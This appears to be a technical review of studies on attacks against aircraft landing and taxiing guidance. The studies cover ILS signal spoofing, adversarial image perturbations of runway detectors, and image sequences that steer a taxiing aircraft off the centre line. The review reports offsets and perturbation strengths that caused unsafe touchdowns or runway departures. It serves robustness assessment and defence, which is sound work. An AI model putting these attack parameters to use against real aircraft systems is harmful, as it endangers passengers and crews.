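Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, studied what happens when an attacker's radio signal overrides the real one. They assumed that the attacker knows the aircraft's position throughout the approach. The attacker started the false signal on final approach and kept adjusting it to the aircraft's movements until touchdown. For each false setting, they ran five automatic landings in the X-Plane flight simulator.

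The table compares the touchdown positions with the reference runway, because the simulated runway may have had a different width. It assumes, as before, that the outer wheel is 4.3 m from the aircraft's centre.

| False localizer offset | Aircraft's centre at touchdown | Outer wheel | Result on a runway 45 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 17 to 18 m off the centre line | About 22 m | On the runway, but outside the 21.3 m touchdown limit |
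| 1.0° | 34 to 35 m | 38 to 40 m | Centre 11 to 13 m beyond the edge |
| 1.5° | 52 m | 56 m | Centre 29 to 30 m beyond the edge |

These results are easy to judge because they are sideways distances at touchdown, measured while the false guidance was steering the aircraft. The aircraft's centre landed on the runway if this distance was less than 22.5 m, half the runway's width. The touchdown limit is stricter, and even the smallest offset in the table exceeds it.

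The distances also show that the aircraft followed the false path completely, since each matches the offset that its false angle would produce about 2,000 m in front of the localizer antenna. On the reference runway, touchdown is 2,860 m from the antenna, so the same angles would put the aircraft 25, 50 and 75 m off the centre line.

The same angular error would have a smaller effect near the ground in a camera than in a localizer. If the attitude is known and the detector places the runway's near corners 0.5 degrees to one side, the position error is about 7.5 m at 860 m from the threshold and 2.5 m at 290 m. A localizer error shrinks much less because the antenna is beyond the far end of the runway. The ILS touchdown distances therefore don't apply to a camera attack of the same angle.

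The ILS errors are also large enough for a good cross-check to catch, unlike the smaller camera biases considered earlier. On the reference approach, a 0.5-degree offset puts the aircraft 36 m off the centre line at a height of 60 m. An independent, accurate localizer signal would trigger the Category II alert at a deviation of 22 m.

Sathaye and colleagues report that lowering the glide path from 3 degrees to 2.9 made the aircraft land almost 800 m beyond the touchdown zone, far outside the permitted area. However, if both paths start from the same antenna, they are only about 10 m apart along the runway at a height of 15 m. ICAO's tolerance for a real glide path is also wider than 0.1 degrees, even for Category III. The 800 m probably reflects how the simulator's automatic landing responded, so an assessor shouldn't use it to convert angles into landing distances.

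The experiment did not measure how pilots would respond. The researchers saw no abrupt change in the readings when the false signal took over, and they considered Category III approaches the most exposed because the crew decides whether to land so late. On a Category I approach, a pilot who saw the 36 m offset at a height of 60 m could not correct it before reaching the runway threshold. By the earlier estimate, the pilot could barely correct it before touchdown, but a go-around would be safer.

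### Worst-case roll and contrast

Theau and Ducoffe tested the whole pipeline from runway image to estimated position, which makes their study the closest camera counterpart to the ILS experiment. They assumed no attacker and searched 100 images for the worst camera roll, alone or combined with a contrast change. Their best search method needs only the pipeline's output, not access to the network's internals.

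This method pushed the median error past the paper's 1,000 m safety limit with roll of up to 10 degrees either way and contrast scaled by 0.7 to 1.4. The standard gradient-based method levelled off at about 500 m. The best method took 2 seconds of computing time per image, which does not measure how long the error would last in flight.

#### What the 201 m median means

The pipeline's median error of about 201 m without any disturbance is not comparable with the Category I vertical requirement of 4 to 6 m, which applies at about 860 m. The median error was also 5.9% of the distance, which suggests a typical distance of a little over 3 km. At that range, the reference aircraft is nearly 50 seconds from the threshold.

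At 860 m, the error would be about 51 m if it stayed at 5.9% of the distance, or about 13 m if it fell with the square of the distance, as an error in the runway's apparent width would. If all of the error were along the track and an altimeter supplied the height, the aircraft would fly between 0.7 and 2.7 m too high or too low. The larger deviation is less than 4 m, but it would use up the low-bias margin of an aircraft that only just meets the touchdown limits.

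The sideways error could matter much more, but Theau and Ducoffe's figure combines all three directions:

total error = √(along-track error² + height error² + sideways error²).

The total is a poor guide to the landing, as these invented examples show. The last column gives the result if the sideways error lasts until touchdown and moves the aircraft by its full amount.

| Along-track error | Height error | Sideways error | Total error | Sideways position at touchdown |
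|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 m | 0 m | 0 m | 201 m | On the centre line |
| 200 m | 10 m | 17 m | 201 m | Outer wheel at the touchdown limit |
| 190 m | 0 m | 66 m | 201 m | More than 40 m beyond the runway edge |
| 0 m | 0 m | 30 m | 30 m | 7.5 m beyond the runway edge |

The first three errors have the same total but very different effects. The last has by far the smallest total, lower than the pipeline's typical total without any disturbance, but it still puts the aircraft beside the runway.

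The first row is probably closest to a normal error, because distance is the least accurate part of a camera's estimate. An attack may not produce the same proportions, so an assessor can't use them to split the total error under attack into its parts.

#### What crossing 1,000 m means

Another pipeline had an average distance error close to 1,000 m in one test set without any disturbance. In *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues tested four sets of about 30 images each, covering two runways. The average error in distance to the runway ranged from 0.25 to 0.52 nautical miles, or about 460 to 960 m. In the worst set, the errors varied so widely that some must have exceeded 1,000 m. With the true corner positions, the average error fell to between 56 and 130 m.

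A result above 1,000 m may therefore be an extreme case of ordinary distance error. Lost detections also count as breaches of Theau and Ducoffe's limit, because they recorded an error of 5,000 m when the network missed the runway or found fewer than four corners. An assessor needs separate counts of lost detections and wrong positions, with sideways and height errors for every image that still produced a position.

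The results by distance are more useful, although they still concern the 1,000 m limit. A roll of about 15 degrees was enough to make at least 90% of images taken within 2,600 m fail. Further out, it took about 30 degrees. An airliner on a stable approach shouldn't bank that far close to the ground, and the 5-degree S-turn considered earlier is much gentler. Ferreira and colleagues report that the original LARD images had roll angles of up to 10 degrees. If LARD 2.0 kept that range, rolls of 15 and 30 degrees were also outside the network's training.

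As a possible remedy, a developer could test leveling the image before detection, using the inertial system's roll angle. This should remove most of the effect of real banking, but it would not help against an attacker who rotated the image data on board, because the inertial system would not register that rotation.

Theau and Ducoffe used only separate images, so their results don't show whether an aircraft would leave its path. They plan to study errors across video sequences next.

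### A percentage that combines distance and angles

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) tests a network trained on both normal and attacked runway images. The training method lets several organisations train a shared network without exchanging their images. The paper applies seven known types of digital attack to 2,221 synthetic test images and 103 real ones. To alter images this way in flight, an attacker would need access to the image data on board.

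The table gives their "detection error", with lower values being better.

| Network and images | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Defended network, normal images | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Defended network, attacked images | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Undefended network, attacked images | 52.5% | 59.1% |

The first two rows compare the same network before and after the attacks, which raised its error by about 2 to 3 percentage points. The paper gives no result for the undefended network on normal images, so the last row can't show how much the attacks raised that network's error. The difference between the last two rows measures the benefit of the defence against these attacks, but may overstate its benefit against others, since the training and test images came from the same attack methods.

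None of these percentages can be converted to a definite value in metres. Each is an average over six quantities: the distance along the track, the vertical and lateral path angles, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. The paper does not explain how it turned distances and angles into percentages. Dividing each error by the true value would not work for an aircraft on the centre line, because the true lateral angle there is zero.

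Each percentage could be the error divided by the range of values in the dataset. LARD's lateral path angle extends 4 degrees to either side, a range of 8 degrees, so a 21.4% error would be 1.7 degrees. At a height of 60 m on the reference approach, that would be about 34 m sideways. The 19.5% error on normal images would be 31 m, so the attacks would have added only 3 m.

But the six errors need not be equal. The attacks might have affected only the estimated pitch, or they might have affected the lateral angle far more than the average suggests. The same percentages are therefore consistent with both no sideways movement and an aircraft beside the runway.

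An assessor should ask Li, Angelov and colleagues for the six errors before they were averaged. With the lateral and vertical path angles and the distance for each image, the assessor could easily calculate the position error in a single image, but not how long that error would last.

Even a clearly defined detection score may not reflect position accuracy. The corner detector that Ferreira and colleagues trained scored above 94% on all four of their detection measures, yet the distances calculated from its detected corners were off by hundreds of metres on average. They found that very small corner errors greatly changed the estimated position.

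### Proofs about runway boxes

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, tried to prove that small image changes could not spoil a runway detection. Their method first calculates a range of positions for each edge of the predicted box, wide enough to cover every permitted change to the image. It then finds the lowest overlap score (IoU) that any box within those ranges could have. The predicted box passes if that score is at least 0.5.

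They applied this to 40 synthetic images of Reykjavik airport in clear weather, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles (about 600 to 2,000 m) from the runway. The table shows the share of boxes that passed with their most precise method.

| Type of change | Smallest strength listed | Middle strength | Largest strength listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern of pixel changes | 97.2% (0.0004) | 75.0% (0.0006) | 27.8% (0.0008) |
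| Uniform brightness | 94.4% (0.004) | 86.1% (0.006) | 66.7% (0.008) |
| Contrast | 82.5% (0.01) | 58.8% (0.02) | 38.1% (0.03) |

The first row covers deliberate digital attacks as well as random noise, because the proof allows every pixel to change independently within the bound. But the permitted changes are tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one step in an ordinary 256-level image.

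The method may be unable to prove that a sound detection is safe, because the ranges it calculates can include boxes that the network would never produce. The 72% of boxes without a proof in the top right cell is therefore not an attack success rate.

#### What an assessor can convert

A pass limits how far the box can be from the runway. An IoU of 0.5 allows a correctly sized box to be 15 m to one side, as calculated earlier, but a box of the wrong size can be further off. A box that covers the runway plus one more runway width on one side still has an IoU of 0.5, but its centre is 22.5 m from the runway's centre line, the largest sideways error that an IoU of 0.5 allows.

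Even the proven result therefore allows an error of half the runway's width. That limit would be far too loose for landing if a system steered towards the centre of the box. A higher IoU threshold would tighten it.

The images were also small, at 256 by 256 pixels. Based on the focal length that Ferreira and colleagues calculated for the original LARD images, one pixel in the reduced images corresponds to about 2.4 m at a distance of 860 m. A box misplaced by one pixel could use up most of the 3 m that ICAO allows for Category III localizer alignment.

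#### What the proof leaves out

An assessor can't convert a box's IoU into a position error without also testing the network that finds the corners.

Cohen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier verification of a corner-finding network. For arbitrary pixel changes, all the runway boxes passed at a strength of 0.0002, but the corner detector reached 100% only at 0.00000001, which is 20,000 times smaller. For changes in image contrast, the two stages had the same limit. The networks and tests differed, so the comparison doesn't directly measure which stage is weaker, but it does show that a proof for the box gives no assurance about the corners.

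The detector was also less stable when the runway was further away. For one distant image, the method could guarantee only an IoU of at least 0.34 under a small brightness change. A correctly sized box about 22 m to one side would have that IoU. The method could not rule out such an error, but the paper doesn't show that the network ever made it. Cohen and colleagues leave open how close the aircraft should be before the detector must be stable, and what IoU it should then achieve. Both values would have to come from the accuracy requirements for the approach.

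### Taxiing within 1.5 m of the centre line

Two studies from 2020 measured the path of a simulated aircraft as it was steered on the ground using camera images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft along the runway's centre line.

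Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of that line at all times. This is a total-error requirement because it covers the aircraft's actual position, not just the network's estimate. In many tests, the aircraft started up to 8 m off the line and could not meet the requirement immediately, so Fremont and colleagues used a looser version that required it to be within 1.5 m after 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

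The researchers ran about 4,000 simulations of the original system with different starting positions, weather and times of day, then retrained the network in several ways.

| Version | Met the looser requirement | Missed it but stayed on the runway | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 35.7% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 14% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 16% | 0.6% |
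| Retrained with extra images of problem areas | 86% | 13.5% | 0.5% |

Between the second and third rows, the share of runs that met the 1.5 m requirement hardly changed, but departures from the runway fell by a factor of more than six. Reporting only that share would have hidden the improvement. It could also hide the effect of an attack that caused many more departures but barely changed the share.

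*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction in a taxiing example. It treats exceeding the permitted offset as a hazard and leaving the side of the runway as the accident that may follow. A landing study should report how often the guidance exceeded its limit and how often the aircraft landed outside the permitted area.

The failures had ordinary causes. TaxiNet performed badly in the early morning, when the aircraft's own shadow was in view, and where another runway crossed its path. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the looser requirement every time, which showed that the network was at fault, not the controller. Researchers testing an attack on landing guidance could use the same check to separate the attack's effect from the autopilot's limits.

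#### Deliberate changes to the taxiing images

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer looked for sequences of small image changes that would steer a taxiing aircraft off course. They used their own small network and a simulated Cessna 208B moving at 5 m/s, with one image per second. They assumed full knowledge of the network and control over every image it received.

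The search counted a failure only when the aircraft was more than 10 m from the centre line. At the smallest attack strength tested, 2% of the brightness range, the aircraft stayed within 5 m and the search found no failure. That result would not satisfy Boeing's 1.5 m requirement, because an aircraft could be 4 m off the line without counting as a failure. An assessor can't combine failure rates from the two studies.

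The attack first caused failures at a strength of 2.8%, after 26 seconds of continuous changes. At 4%, it needed 11 seconds, almost as long as the reference aircraft takes to fly from a height of 60 m to the threshold. Testing with random noise can badly underestimate an attack: random changes of 3.5% never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the line, but deliberately chosen changes of the same strength pushed it past 10 m.

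The 3.5% case also shows a weakness in the simple model used earlier to judge duration. A constant push to one side did not cause a failure. The successful sequence turned the aircraft one way and then the other, so it swung further than a steady error would have taken it. The earlier model leaves out this swing, so it predicts that a reversing error does less harm than a constant one. For an autopilot that tends to overshoot, an assessor should ask for tests with slowly reversing errors as well as steady ones.

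These distances don't transfer to a landing. Julian and colleagues' network controlled the rudder directly, without the smoothing and inertial data that a landing system would use. The attack's success also depended on where the aircraft crossed the dashed centre line, so the same sequence could fail from a different starting point.

### The studies side by side

The table sets out what each study tested and the requirement, if any, that its results can be compared with.

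| Study and target | Access assumed | Metric and magnitude | Distance | Duration | Closed loop | Comparable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sathaye and colleagues: ILS guidance | Radio transmitter and live aircraft position | 17 to 52 m sideways at touchdown | Final approach to touchdown | Until touchdown | Yes | Touchdown limits and runway width |
| Theau and Ducoffe: runway corners and position | No attacker; natural roll and contrast | Median total error above 1,000 m | Mostly reported across all distances | Single images | No | None without separate sideways and height errors |
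| Li, Angelov and colleagues: runway position and attitude | Control of image data | 21.4% (synthetic) and 29.0% (real) average error, with defence | Not reported separately | Single images | No | None without the six separate errors |
| Cohen and colleagues: runway box | Any change to image data within a small bound | 27.8 to 97.2% of boxes proven to keep an IoU of 0.5, for arbitrary pixel changes | 600 to 2,000 m | Single images | No | None for aircraft position |
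| Fremont and colleagues: taxiing position | No attacker; natural conditions | 44.8% missed the looser requirement; 9.1% left the runway | Taxiing, starting up to 2,000 m along the runway | 30 s runs | Yes | Boeing's 1.5 m taxiing requirement |
| Julian and colleagues: taxiing position | Full knowledge of the network and control of image data | More than 10 m from the centre line | Taxiing, up to 200 m | 11 to 46 s | Yes | The study's own 10 m limit |

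Only the ILS experiment can be compared directly with a landing requirement. The three runway-image studies used separate images, so none shows how an autopilot would respond to the errors. The two taxiing studies show the effect on the aircraft's path, but their limits apply to a much slower aircraft on the ground.

The runway-image studies also didn't report whether a monitor would have rejected the attacked images. If the detected corners all fit the same wrong position, they leave no residual for a monitor to detect. Even if future work converts the errors into metres, two attacks with the same 10 m error could carry very different risks, because a monitor might reject one and miss the other.

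### Patches, markings and lights

None of these studies placed a printed patch, a painted marking or a light near a runway and measured the resulting landing error. Two searches of a preprint archive also found no such attack on a runway detector with results reported in metres or degrees. The searches did not cover news reports or the wider web, so this is weak evidence that no such work exists. Manufacturers and governments may also have run unpublished tests.

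The nearest result in the taxiing work comes from Fremont and colleagues, who initially varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway but dropped it because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. They did not choose the mark to deceive the network, so the result is weak evidence of how a deliberate mark would affect it. The result is also specific to one network and camera position.

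*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) altered the camera images that a spacecraft uses to approach another object. It reported position errors in metres and attitude errors in degrees. It then connected the camera to a simple guidance system and showed whether the spacecraft still reached its target when the attack started at different points. Its distances don't apply to an aircraft, but a runway study could report the same kinds of result.

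Researchers already have much of what they need for that test. Shoouri and colleagues' landing simulation steers by camera and records the aircraft's position in metres. Its software predicts where each runway feature should appear next and ignores a detection that jumps too far from the last one. An attack that succeeds on a single image might therefore fail in this simulation, but one that shifted the detected corners gradually might still work. The system takes its height from a barometer because the camera's height estimates were less reliable, so the test would be more informative about sideways errors than height errors.
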